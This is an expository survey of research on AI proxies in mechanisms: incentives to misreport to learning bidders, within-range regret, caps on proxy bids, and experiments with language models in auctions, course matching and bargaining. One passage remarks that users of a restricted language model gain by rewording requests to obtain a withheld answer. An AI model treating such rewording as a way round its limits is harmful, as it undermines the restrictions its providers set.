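When both advertisers report their values honestly, their proxies' bids climb together as each tries to slightly outbid the other. Once the bids reach 0.5, winning the top slot earns an advertiser no more than taking the bottom slot with a bid of zero, so one proxy drops to zero and the climb starts again. An advertiser who understates her value makes her own proxy drop to zero sooner, and one who overstates it makes the other proxy bid zero more often. If both advertisers choose their reports in their own interest, one reports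 as high a value as possible and the other reports about 0.54.

| Situation | First advertiser's gain | Second advertiser's gain | Auctioneer's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary equilibrium, no learning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Learning proxies, honest reports | 0.52 | 0.52 | 31% |
| Learning proxies, both misreport | 0.83 | 0.50 | 11% |

So the advertisers keep 89 percent of the total without communicating. Each would prefer to be the one that reports a high value, but if both do, both lose money. Kolumbus and Nisan took the pattern of bids behind these figures from simulations and could not derive it from theory. The calculation also assumes that the advertisers know each other's values, which real competitors may only be able to guess.

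### Changing what the rival learns

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, traced the gains to a general cause. A regret-minimising proxy responds to its rivals' behaviour without accounting for how they learn from its own. The user can account for this by making a false report, which commits her proxy to behaving differently and can lead the rival's proxy to adapt in her favour.

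In one example, two firms choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity, each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit, and each reports its cost to a learning proxy that sets its output. If both are honest, each earns 1/36. If only one firm misreports, giving a cost of 3/8, its proxy produces more than it should at the true cost, the other proxy responds by producing less, and the first firm earns 1/32. If both firms misreport, each choosing its best report given the other's, they both report 2/5, produce too much and earn only 1/50 each. Buyers benefit from the lower price.

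In variants of matching pennies, where one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ, each user usually has a reason to misreport. But once both have misreported and neither wants to change again, they earn exactly what they would have earned if both had been honest. In the two-firm model, neither firm gains by misreporting to its proxy while the other is honest if one firm would produce nothing anyway or if both have zero costs.

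A principal may also be able to influence a rival's proxy more directly. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) let principals tell their proxies to pay other proxies for particular actions. They show that in both first-price and second-price auctions, if nobody is paying, some principal gains by starting. In second-price auctions, the resulting equilibrium can leave the auctioneer with almost no revenue. In first-price auctions with two bidders, revenue is low but stays above zero. The first-price auction's good result therefore protects only against false values, not against payments between proxies. This analysis is also theoretical, and it requires a way for proxies to send each other money.

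### Within-range regret

Dube's paper of July 2026 describes the incentive to misreport for any kind of mechanism. Let π(t) be the message that the proxy sends after a report of t. The reachable set contains every message π(t) that some report can produce. For a principal of true type v, let U(m) be her average utility when her proxy sends m, the other proxies keep to their rules, and the other principals are honest. Then

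- within-range regret is the largest U(m) among the reachable messages, minus U(π(v)),
- the gain from misreporting is the largest U(π(t)) among all reports t, minus U(π(v)).

Dube proves that the two are equal. As t ranges over all possible reports, π(t) ranges over exactly the reachable messages, so the two maximums are equal. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and Dube presents it as a generalisation and renaming of Kolumbus and Nisan's reversal, not as a new theorem about manipulation.

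It is still useful because it separates two faults. A proxy may choose badly among the messages it can send, or it may be unable to send a good one. Only the first fault gives its principal a reason to lie. The table shows three proxies that bid in first-price auctions for a principal with value 80, when everyone's value lies between 0 and 100. In the first and third rows, the single rival uses the halving proxy. In the second row, four rivals each bid four-fifths of their value.

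| Proxy | Gain if she is honest | Best gain from any report | Best gain from any bid | Within-range regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bids three-quarters of the report, one rival | 20 | 32 | 32 | 12 |
| Bids half of the report, four rivals | 2.5 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Always bids 30, one rival | 30 | 30 | 32 | 0 |

The third proxy ignores what its principal tells it, so she has no reason to lie to it. It happens to bid sensibly for a value of 80, but it would be useless to someone with a value of 20. Zero within-range regret therefore doesn't make a proxy good. In 60,000 randomly generated games, Dube found that within-range regret was smaller than the full regret over all messages in 58 percent of cases, with averages of 1.17 and 1.64 respectively.

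A loyal proxy always picks the available message that is best for its user, so its within-range regret is zero in any mechanism. The user therefore can't gain by misreporting to it, even if the proxy has few messages to choose from. The designers of some language-model proxies assume that users describe themselves honestly, and Dube's result gives the condition under which that assumption is safe.

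Within-range regret differs from the regret that learning proxies minimise. In the earlier example, the principal's value is 0.4. If her rival reports 0.5 and she reports honestly, her proxy's learning regret ends up at zero, because no fixed bid would have made a profit against the bids that the rival's proxy actually made. But a report of 1 would have changed those bids and gained her 0.13 per auction. Applying Dube's definition here requires treating the proxy's whole course of bidding as a single message and holding the rival's learning rule fixed, not its bids. The proxy then has a within-range regret of at least 0.13, even though its learning regret is zero.

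This also explains why the auction format alone doesn't determine whether a user benefits from reporting honestly. A proxy that simply passes on the reported value is loyal in a second-price auction and disloyal in a first-price one, while the reverse is true of Kolumbus and Nisan's learning proxies.

### Limits on what a proxy may do

Providers often restrict their proxies, for instance with a cap on bids or a filter on what the software may send. Dube considers limits that only remove messages from the reachable set and never add new ones, and asks for three properties:

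- The limit is binding, meaning that an honest report no longer leads to the message that was best for the principal.
- The limit is truthful, meaning that honest reporting is still optimal.
- The limit preserves capability, meaning that some report still leads to the best message.

If there is a single best message, no limit can be binding, leave that message reachable, and keep honesty optimal. If honesty is optimal and the best message is reachable, an honest report must do as well as that message. No other message does as well, so the honest report must lead to it, and the limit isn't binding. Like the identity, this follows quickly from the definitions, but it means that anyone who designs a limit has to give up one of the three properties.

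Consider a first-price auction against one rival whose bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. A principal with value 200 who bids b gains (200 − b) × b/300 on average, which is largest at b = 100, half her value. A good proxy therefore bids half of what she reports. Suppose the provider adds a soft cap that leaves bids up to 40 unchanged and reduces any higher bid to 40 plus 40 percent of the excess. The proxy's bid of 100 becomes 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 64, and her average gain falls from 33.33 to 29.01, a loss of 4.32. If she reports 380 instead, the proxy bids 190, the cap reduces this to 40 + 0.4 × 150 = 100, and her average gain returns to 33.33.

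If a hard cap instead cuts every bid to at most 40, an honest report gains her 21.33. That is 12 less than before, but no other report would gain her more.

| Limit | Bid after an honest report of 200 | Average gain | Best gain from any report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| Soft cap | 64 | 29.01 | 33.33 |
| Hard cap at 40 | 40 | 21.33 | 21.33 |

Any limit that moves the honest bid away from the best one causes the honest principal some loss. The provider can choose how much of that loss she can recover by lying to her proxy. With the soft cap she can recover all 4.32, and with the hard cap she can recover none of the 12.

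The same reasoning applies outside auctions. If a restricted language model can still produce the answer a user wants but won't give it in response to an honest request, the user has an incentive to reword the request.

These results concern one principal at a time. If every principal adjusts to the limits, a second-price auction with proxies that pass on reported values can end with the same winners and prices as before, and only the reports change. In other settings, a limit can do harm even though it leaves each principal's best message available. Dube uses the stag hunt, in which two players each earn 4 if both hunt a stag, a player who hunts the stag alone earns 0, and a player who hunts a hare always earns 3. Against a partner who is equally likely to do either, the hare is the better choice, and a limit that removes the stag leaves that choice available. But the limit also rules out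 the equilibrium in which both hunt the stag, so the most they can earn together falls from 8 to 6.

### A test on 25 language models

In July 2026, Dube tested the soft cap on 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model bid for a client in the auction just described and was told to maximise the client's expected surplus. The models didn't know about the cap, because Dube's program applied it to their bids afterwards. For each model, the program tried 25 reported values from 50 to 650 and calculated how much a client with a true value of 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300 could gain by misreporting.

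With every model, clients could gain on average by overstating their value. Seventeen of the models bid half of the report each time, up to a maximum of 300, and so produced identical results:

| True value | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-range regret | 0.12 | 1.47 | 4.32 | 8.67 | 14.40 |
| Best report as a multiple of the true value | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.88 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

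Their average within-range regret was 5.79. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, had the lowest, at 2.24. Small models scored lower because they bid imprecisely, not because they served honest clients better.

Once a model bids half of the report, the figures in the table follow from the cap by arithmetic. The test therefore shows that many current models can work out the best bid in a simple auction and illustrates how a cap affects that bid, but it doesn't provide 17 separate pieces of evidence for the theory. The second-price version is a little more informative because honest bidding is optimal there without a cap, so any reason to lie must come from the cap. The five models that Dube tried bid the reported value, and their clients could still gain by reporting about 1.54 times their true value on average.

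Dube also compared a limit applied after the proxy has chosen with one that the proxy takes into account when choosing. In the second case, the same five models chose from a menu of bids equal to a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the report. Four of them picked half, which reduced within-range regret from 5.79 to zero. GPT-4o usually picked three-quarters, so its clients would have gained by understating their value, and its regret rose from 5.77 to 9.39.

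In another version, Dube gave the models the formula for the soft cap and asked them to allow for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so perfectly and Claude Sonnet 5 almost perfectly, with regrets of 0.00 and 0.09. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 got the arithmetic wrong and had regrets between 9 and 14, higher than when they weren't told about the cap.

The menu and the cap allow different bids, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the limit applies. More importantly, both successful versions restored honesty by making the limit ineffective. The menu included the best bid, and a model that accounts for the soft cap submits 190 so that the bid after the cap is 100. A provider that wanted lower bids for its own reasons would not get them this way and would need something like the hard cap, which Dube also applied to the bids he had collected. Honest reporting was then optimal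 with all 25 models, but the hard cap cost the client 16.2 on average.

The study is a preprint by a single author, who imposed the cap himself, and it did not measure the restrictions that companies build into their models. The auction is simplified, with one rival whose bids follow a known uniform distribution, and the reports were numbers rather than sentences. No human principal took part. A program found the best lies by trying 25 reports using the outcome formula, whereas a real client who doesn't know about the cap would have to discover it from wins and losses.

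### Estimating the incentive from samples

If a proxy's rule is a short table of reports and bids, you can compute its within-range regret by checking each entry. A language model can receive far too many possible reports to list, and the rivals may have too many possible types as well. Dube shows that computing the regret exactly is then #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical puzzle.

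Dube proposes to estimate the gain from misreporting instead. A tester draws many random combinations of principals' types, runs the proxies on honest and false reports, and records the largest average gain from lying. The resulting certificate gives an upper bound on the gain, a confidence level and the version of the proxies tested. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many. A tester who fails to find the best lie will report too small a gain, and Dube notes that existing neural-network methods tend to underestimate it. He recommends search methods and statistical bounds that err on the high side.

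A certificate covers only the version of the proxy that the tester examined. To avoid retesting after every small update, Dube adds a safety margin to the estimate and tracks how far the proxies' messages have moved since the last test. Suppose there are n proxies and moving one message by one unit changes anyone's utility by at most L. If no message has moved by more than Δ, the gain from lying has risen by at most 2LnΔ. With two proxies, L = 1 and a safety margin of 2, the tester has to repeat the estimate once the bids have drifted by 0.5 since the last test. The number of tests therefore depends on how much the proxies change rather than how often they are updated.

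The drift rule rests on assumptions that may be hard to meet. Near a tie, moving a bid by one cent can decide who wins, so a small change in a message can have a large effect on utility. The bound is more plausible on average, when rivals' bids are well spread out, as in Dube's test. The drift is also the largest change over all possible reports, so measuring it for a language model would require searching a huge range of wordings. Outside testers would also need to know about each update, but several models in Dube's test ran under names that a provider can point to a new version without notice.

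Even a perfect certificate would show only that a principal can't gain by lying to her proxy. The proxy with the hard cap would pass, with an estimated gain from lying of zero, although it costs a principal with value 200 more than a third of what she could have earned. Dube leaves open how to certify that a proxy works for its principal and not for the company that runs it.

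## Experiments with language models in auctions and matching

Testing whether a proxy serves its principal requires knowing what the principal wants. Experimenters therefore assign values to a simulated bidder or student, let a language model act for it, and compare the result with the best result for those values.

A proxy has to find out what its principal wants and turn that into the right message for the mechanism, but most experiments test only one of these abilities. A proxy could know that an item is worth 100 to its principal and still bid 100 in a first-price auction, where winning at that price gains the principal nothing. It could also apply the right bidding formula to a wrong estimate of the item's value. The results depend heavily on the model, and most of the models tested were well behind the best ones of late 2026.

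### Bids on bundles

In a combinatorial auction, people can bid on bundles as well as on single items, as in Ausubel and Milgrom's auction for radio licences. They can do this with an XOR bid, which lists bundles and a value for each, and means that the bidder wants at most one of them. Any bundle that isn't on the list has the same value as the most valuable listed bundle it contains.

Suppose a bidder at a sale of electronics lists a tablet at 300, headphones at 200, and the tablet with a stylus at 380. The tablet and headphones together count as worth 300. If she would pay 500 for the two, she has to list that pair as well. A bidder who has a separate use for each of six items would have to list all 63 bundles.

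A proxy can build the list by asking the principal questions. In a value query, it asks what a particular bundle is worth to her. In a demand query, it gives her a price for every bundle and asks whether she is happy with a particular one at those prices. If she isn't, she names a bundle she would prefer.

Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, put language-model proxies into an auction that uses these queries:

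1. The auctioneer collects an XOR bid from every proxy and finds the division of the items with the highest total reported value.
2. The auctioneer sets each bidder's price for a bundle equal to its value in her proxy's current bid, and asks each proxy whether its principal is satisfied with her share at those prices.
3. If somebody isn't satisfied, her proxy updates its bid and the auctioneer starts again from step 1. The auction ends when everyone is satisfied.

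Each of these prices equals the proxy's estimate of the bundle's value, so a bundle is worth more to the principal than its price only if the proxy has undervalued it. The bundle she says she would prefer at these prices is the one the proxy has undervalued most.

The classical proxy for this auction, which doesn't use a language model, starts with an empty list. When its principal names a bundle she prefers, it asks what the bundle is worth. It then removes one item at a time, asks again, and leaves out any item whose removal doesn't change the value. It adds the remaining items to the list as one entry. With six items, adding an entry can take a demand query and up to six value queries. The proxy eventually learns the principal's values exactly, but only after many questions.

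### A proxy that guesses

The language-model proxies keep a transcript of everything the principal and the auctioneer have told them. They also keep a candidate bid, which is an XOR bid containing what they currently believe about the principal's values. Huang and colleagues built them up in stages:

1. In the simplest version, the model reads the transcript, a description of the auction, and the proposed bundle and prices. It then either tells the auctioneer that the principal is satisfied, asks her for the value of a bundle it has picked, or makes a demand query. It adds any value it learns to the candidate bid.
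2. The next version also estimates a value for every bundle it hasn't asked about. It cuts these estimates by a quarter to avoid overbidding, and sends them to the auctioneer along with the values the principal gave.
3. A further version starts with one open question in ordinary words, which the model chooses.

Huang and colleagues counted how often each proxy had to consult its principal before the auction reached 75 percent of the highest possible total value. The classical proxy and the simplest language-model version each needed ten interactions. The version with estimates needed four, and the one with an open question needed two. So the model was no better than the classical procedure at choosing queries, but it needed fewer interactions when it could guess the answers to questions it had not asked. For example, a bidder who says she has no use for a second pair of headphones gives the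 proxy information about every bundle that contains two pairs.

Guesses can be wrong, and stopping an auction at 75 percent wastes a quarter of the possible value. Huang and colleagues therefore also tried a hybrid that switches to the classical procedure after ten rounds and gradually shrinks its guesses towards zero. It eventually reached the best allocation, though the classical proxy learned a bidder's exact values in about ten fewer steps.

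GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, played both the proxies and the 27 simulated bidders. It first wrote a description of each bidder's tastes, then used that text to assign a value to every bundle. The proxy was therefore estimating values that the same model had generated, which may have made its task easier. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash derived similar values from the same descriptions, so the values don't depend on one company's model. However, the two models' values may still be closer to each other than to a person's.

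The experiment also assumes that bidders are honest with their proxies. At the prices described above, a principal whose proxy knows her values exactly pays the full value of her bundle and gains nothing, so she has a reason to understate those values. Huang and colleagues leave this problem to later work, noting that it is hard even to define a profitable lie when principals describe their wishes in ordinary language.

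### One paragraph about courses

Business schools such as Wharton assign courses with a system called Course Match. Students enter a value for each course and adjustments for pairs of courses that go well or badly together. In a laboratory experiment, students made little use of the adjustments and sometimes made mistakes. A later system also asks students to compare pairs of timetables, which is easier but tedious.

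*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests a proxy that answers the comparisons for the student. She writes one paragraph about what she wants, and the proxy uses it to answer about 300 comparisons. These answers train a neural network that predicts how much she would value each timetable. In simulation, proxies running on Llama 3.1 8B or a ChatGPT model chose the timetable the student preferred 72 to 75 percent of the time. Students received timetables worth 19 to 22 percent more to them than with the form alone. When students answered 20 comparisons themselves, the value rose by 14.2 percent. The proxy made more mistakes than a student would, but made up for them by answering fifteen times as many questions.

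The accuracy of the proxy matters a great deal. Soumalias and colleagues replaced it with a program that gave the right answer at a fixed rate:

| Share of comparisons answered correctly | Change in value compared with the form alone |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

They also prove that any accuracy above 50 percent is enough in principle, because the student's true values then fit the noisy answers best. But in the simulation, a proxy that was right 55 percent of the time left students worse off than having no proxy. A real model, Llama, came close to this level when it answered without a template that made it reason step by step. Its accuracy dropped to about 60 percent, and the gain was no longer statistically significant.

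The students' true values came from a simulator fitted to laboratory data, whereas the model generated the values in the auction experiment. Llama only turned the students' values into a paragraph. Soumalias and colleagues gave every course unlimited seats to isolate the learning problem, so the proxies never competed for a place and students had little to gain by exaggerating how much they wanted a popular course.

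### Bidding with a known value

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024, revised September 2026) told each model its value directly instead of using questions in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. Three copies of the same model bid against each other once, with instructions to maximise expected profit. In the basic auctions, values were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 49. The best bid is then the full value in a second-price auction and two-thirds of it in a first-price auction.

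Shah and colleagues also tested ascending clock auctions, in which the price rises in small steps and every bidder decides at each step whether to stay in or quit. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the last rival quit, so the outcome is the same as in a second-price auction. In these auctions, the bidders had related values, each made up of a part that all bidders share and a private part.

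The table shows the average distance between the actual bid and the best bid, as a percentage of the average best bid. Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human figures from summary statistics in older experiments, so the human figures are rough.

| Auction | People | Llama 3 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 38.2 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 0.1 |
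| Second-price, independent values | 5.7 | 54.9 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 0.2 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 53.1 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| Ascending clock, related values | 3.5 | too few bids | too few bids | 0.8 | 5.7 | no bids |

GPT-5-mini, from August 2025, was the only model that reasoned at length before answering, and its sealed bids were almost perfect.

The same percentage error costs more in some auctions than in others. For example, a bidder with a value of 30 might face two rivals who bid as theory recommends. In the first-price auction, GPT-4o's bids were off by about 4.50 on average, usually too high. Bidding 24.50 instead of the recommended 20 would cut this bidder's average gain from 3.75 to 3.09, or by 17 percent. In the second-price auction, GPT-4o's bids were off by about 2.10 on average, usually too low. Bidding 27.90 instead of 30 would cut the average gain by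 only about 0.05, or 1.4 percent, because the higher rival bid rarely falls between 27.90 and 30.

People in laboratory experiments usually make the opposite error in second-price auctions, bidding above their value. Of the five models, only Claude 3.5 Haiku also overbid.

Shah and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models can stand in for people when designers compare auction formats. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do. Wherever there were enough bids to compare, they also did better with a rising clock than with a sealed bid. In a simplified version of eBay, 63 percent of GPT-4o's decisive bids came in the last scheduled period when the closing time was fixed, but only 7 percent did when a late bid extended the auction. Human bidders showed the same difference between eBay, where the closing time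 was fixed, and Amazon's early auction site, where late bids extended the auction.

Llama reversed the order of the first two formats, and GPT-5-mini made too few errors to produce a meaningful order. Although a principal doesn't need a proxy that makes human mistakes, the order suggests that a weak proxy is safer in formats where an honest bid is the best one.

GPT-5-mini did much worse when the item was worth the same to everyone and each bidder had only a rough estimate of its value. The winner of such an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the most, so a sensible bidder has to allow for this. GPT-5-mini's error was 30 percent in the first-price format and 15 percent in the second-price format, based on 30 bids in each. Many real purchases are partly like this, such as a used laptop that the buyer may want to resell.

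### Obvious strategyproofness

The second-price auction and the ascending clock are both strategyproof, but it is easier to see that honesty is safe in the clock auction. In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li defined a stricter property, obvious strategyproofness, to capture this difference. A mechanism has it if, at any point where a participant could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst outcome of continuing honestly is at least as good as the best outcome of departing.

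Suppose a bidder's value is 100 and the clock price has risen to 60. If she quits now, she gains nothing, and if she stays in until the price reaches 100, she gains nothing at worst, so she should stay whatever she thinks of her rivals. With sealed bids, an honest bid of 100 might gain nothing, while a bid of 60 might win at a very low price. To see that bidding 100 is still at least as good, she has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids.

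*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested whether this also helps language models. With sealed second-price bids and values from 0 to 49, Gemma 3 27B bid 5.3 below its value on average, GPT-4o 3.3 below, Gemini 2.0 Flash 1.6 below and Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.5 below. Some bids were 10 to 20 off. A bidder with a value of 30 who bids 15, for example, gives up half of her average gain. With the clock, the average shortfall dropped to 0.3 for Gemma, 0.5 for GPT-4o, 1.2 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude, and most of the large errors disappeared.

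Changing the prompt can help too. Laying out the possible outcomes of a bid roughly halved the errors, while asking the models to think about their opponents' beliefs made play worse overall. The models also wrote a short plan before each bid, and Zhu and colleagues scored these plans for signs that the model understood the auction. The prompts that improved the bids didn't improve the plans correspondingly, so a provider or user can't judge a proxy from its explanations alone.

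More capable models were already close to honest bidding in these auctions, so easier formats could improve their bidding only a little. This fits Dube's July 2026 test, in which most of the 25 models found the best bid in a simple first-price auction.

### Knowing the right bid and sending it

A model may work out the right strategy but fail to carry it out. In Shah and colleagues' clock auctions, GPT-5-mini stated the best strategy at the outset but never went through the steps of staying or quitting, so it made no usable bids.

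*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) covers six small open models that reason before answering, including Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-mini-reasoning. The models chose from a menu of bids in 432 scenarios, half of them built from eBay closing prices and half from a simulated advertising market. They sometimes passed over the best bid even when it ranked first by the values in their own written reasoning, and their wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu. Part of the problem was how the experimenters asked for the answer. Phi-4-mini-reasoning's score rose from 42 to 84 percent when they closed its reasoning section before asking for a bid.

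Software around the model can cause similar errors. In an early run for *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), the experimenters' program read the first number in Llama 4 Scout's answer as its bid instead of the last, which made the model look less honest than it was. A real proxy with the same bug would have sent the wrong bid to the market. In later runs, Llama 4 Scout and another Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, each took part in the same strategyproof mechanism 30 times. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value of 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B bid between 75 and 100 and hit its exact value only once. The outcome was efficient in all 60 runs, so an operator who looked only at who won would have seen no difference between the models.

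### Matching without prices

Matching mechanisms assign people to schools, jobs or nursery places without prices. In the best known, deferred acceptance, applicants apply to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicant and rejects the others. Rejected applicants then apply to their next choice, and this continues until nobody is rejected. An applicant can't gain by submitting a false ranking, because a rejection by one school doesn't hurt her chances at the next.

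Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested GPT-5.2, with its extra reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in versions from late 2025. In each market, five applicants submitted rankings of five places, and everyone knew everyone's preferences. Besides deferred acceptance, the experiment covered four other mechanisms:

- Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance reruns the procedure after removing applications that blocked someone else without helping the applicant.
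- Random serial dictatorship puts applicants in a random order and lets each pick the best remaining place.
- Top trading cycles lets applicants swap places at which they have high priority.
- The Boston mechanism makes every acceptance final at once, so an applicant who wastes her first choice on a popular school may also lose her second.

The table compares how often applicants submitted their true ranking. The human figures come from earlier experiments, and only the experiments on the first two mechanisms used closely matching instructions and preferences.

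| Mechanism | Strategyproof for applicants | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | no | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | yes | mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |

People were more honest in efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance than in ordinary deferred acceptance, although only the ordinary version is strategyproof. The models followed the theory more closely, except with top trading cycles, where Gemini was less honest than in the efficiency-adjusted version. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the rules of top trading cycles may have been too complicated for Gemini.

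In the Boston mechanism, which isn't strategyproof, a loyal proxy sometimes has to misreport the applicant's preferences. The models often did so, and many got a better place that way. In the efficiency-adjusted version, misreporting often backfired. The rate of honest reporting therefore measures loyalty only when honesty is the applicant's best strategy.

The wording of the task also affected the results. The job, high school and nursery versions of the experiment had identical rules and preferences, but applicants were less honest in the job version, particularly with GPT-5.2. When Zhu and colleagues told their four models that a rejected applicant moves on to her next choice, the average error in the rankings for deferred acceptance fell from 4.2 to 0.2 percent.

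Some of the models Hoshino and colleagues tested identified the mechanism and its best strategy without a hint in the prompt, presumably because both appeared in their training data. They may do worse with a mechanism that nobody has written about.

Hoshino and colleagues also let the models find partners by talking to each other. A result is stable if no applicant and school would both have preferred each other to the partners they got. Deferred acceptance gave a stable result in at least 86 percent of runs in every setting. When the experimenters paired the models at random for conversations, the figure was never above 60 percent. When applicants chose whom to talk to, the results varied widely and in a few settings were as good as with deferred acceptance.

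### Real wishes

In all of these experiments, the principal's values existed before the proxy acted. The bidding and matching models received these values directly. In the other two studies, the proxies had to learn them from simulated principals whose values were already complete and consistent. Huang and colleagues' bidders, for example, answered value and demand queries from a stored list of values for every bundle.

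A person has no such list and may never have thought about what a tablet and headphones are worth together. Her answer may also depend on how the proxy asks. The model that wrote the students' paragraphs was given all the relevant values, but a real student might forget to mention that she can't come in on Fridays.

None of these studies tested the whole path from a person's words to the market result. Suppose a collector would pay 100 for a stamp, but her description leads the proxy to estimate her value at 80. In a second-price auction, the proxy then bids 80, which would be optimal if its estimate were right but is too low for her. A tester who knew only the proxy's estimate would find nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, the tester would need separate evidence of how much she values the stamp, such as what she bids when she takes part herself.

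## Experiments in which agents bargain over price

In a second-price auction, a proxy can safely submit its principal's full value because her bid doesn't set the price she pays, but in bargaining her offer usually does. Suppose a collector would pay up to 100 for a stamp and the owner would sell it for anything above 60. If her proxy tells the owner that she would pay 100, he has no reason to accept less. A loyal proxy therefore doesn't reveal her reservation price and offers less than that.

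The collector should still be honest with a loyal proxy, but an experimenter can no longer judge the proxy by how close its offer comes to her value. The proxy may get her a poor deal because it bargains badly, because it gives something away to the other side, or because it ignores an instruction such as a budget. The experimenter can't tell which from the final price alone.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

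Some worthwhile trades fail even if both sides bargain perfectly. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller with one item and one buyer. Each knows what the item is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, each has a positive probability density everywhere in its own range, and the ranges overlap. Under these conditions, no mechanism can have all of the following properties:

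- It is Bayesian incentive compatible.
- Neither trader expects to lose by taking part, whatever the item is worth to them.
- No outsider puts in money.
- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.

By the revelation principle, the result also applies to every equilibrium of every voluntary bargaining game, including games in which two proxies haggle in ordinary language.

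To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the item is worth 0.8 to the buyer and 0.4 to the seller. One way to make honesty optimal is to charge the buyer the lowest value she could have reported and still got the item, which is 0.4, and to pay the seller the highest value he could have reported and still sold it, which is 0.8. Somebody else has to pay the 0.4 difference. The average subsidy over all pairs of traders is 1/6 per pair, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no mechanism with the other three properties can work with a smaller one.

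The conditions matter. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade, and neither side has a reason to lie. A fixed price also works if the seller's highest possible value is below the buyer's lowest.

The paper also considers a broker who controls the only channel between the two traders and wants to maximise its profit. With values between 0 and 1, the broker does best by allowing a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.5. The buyer and seller in the example would then not trade, although they could gain 0.4 between them.

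### How much a loyal proxy should hold back

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple game that gives a benchmark for this. The buyer and the seller each submit a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade halfway between the two. With values equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the game has an equilibrium in which

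- a buyer with value v offers ⅔v + 1/12,
- a seller with value c asks for ⅔c + 1/4.

The buyer with a value of 0.8 offers about 0.617, and the seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.517. They trade at about 0.567, so the buyer gains about 0.233 and the seller about 0.167. The offer reaches the asking price only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25, so a buyer with a value of 0.6 would not have bought from this seller.

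The table shows what the buyer with a value of 0.8 gains on average from different offers if the seller keeps to the equilibrium.

| Offer | Chance of a trade | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (her full value) | 82.5% | 0.113 |
| 0.617 | 55% | 0.151 |
| 0.50 | 37.5% | 0.136 |
| 0.35 | 15% | 0.071 |

If a buyer's proxy offers her full value, she loses a quarter of what she could have gained, and if it offers far too little, she loses more than half. In this equilibrium, only 56 percent of the worthwhile trades happen, but the missed trades would have gained little, so the traders get 84 percent of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, with these values, no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game yields a larger share of the gains.

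The benchmark applies to a single exchange of offers. There is no comparable formula for proxies that chat for several rounds, so experimenters usually compare the proxies with each other or compare their deals with an even split.

### Getting a good price

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared models as buyers and sellers. They collected the retail prices of 100 real cars, electronic devices and properties, and used GPT-4o to estimate what each had cost the seller. Nine models bargained over 50 of these products, each playing both roles against every model, including itself. Both proxies received the retail price. The seller's proxy also received the cost, and the buyer's proxy received its principal's budget. They had up to 30 rounds to agree.

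OpenAI's o3 got the best prices in both roles, and GPT-3.5 got the worst. The choice of seller mattered more than the choice of buyer. The average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points between buyers when GPT-3.5 was selling, but by up to 14.9 points between sellers when GPT-3.5 was buying. The table compares several pairings over the same 39 negotiations, all of which ended in a deal.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from retail | Total paid, compared with first row |
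|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

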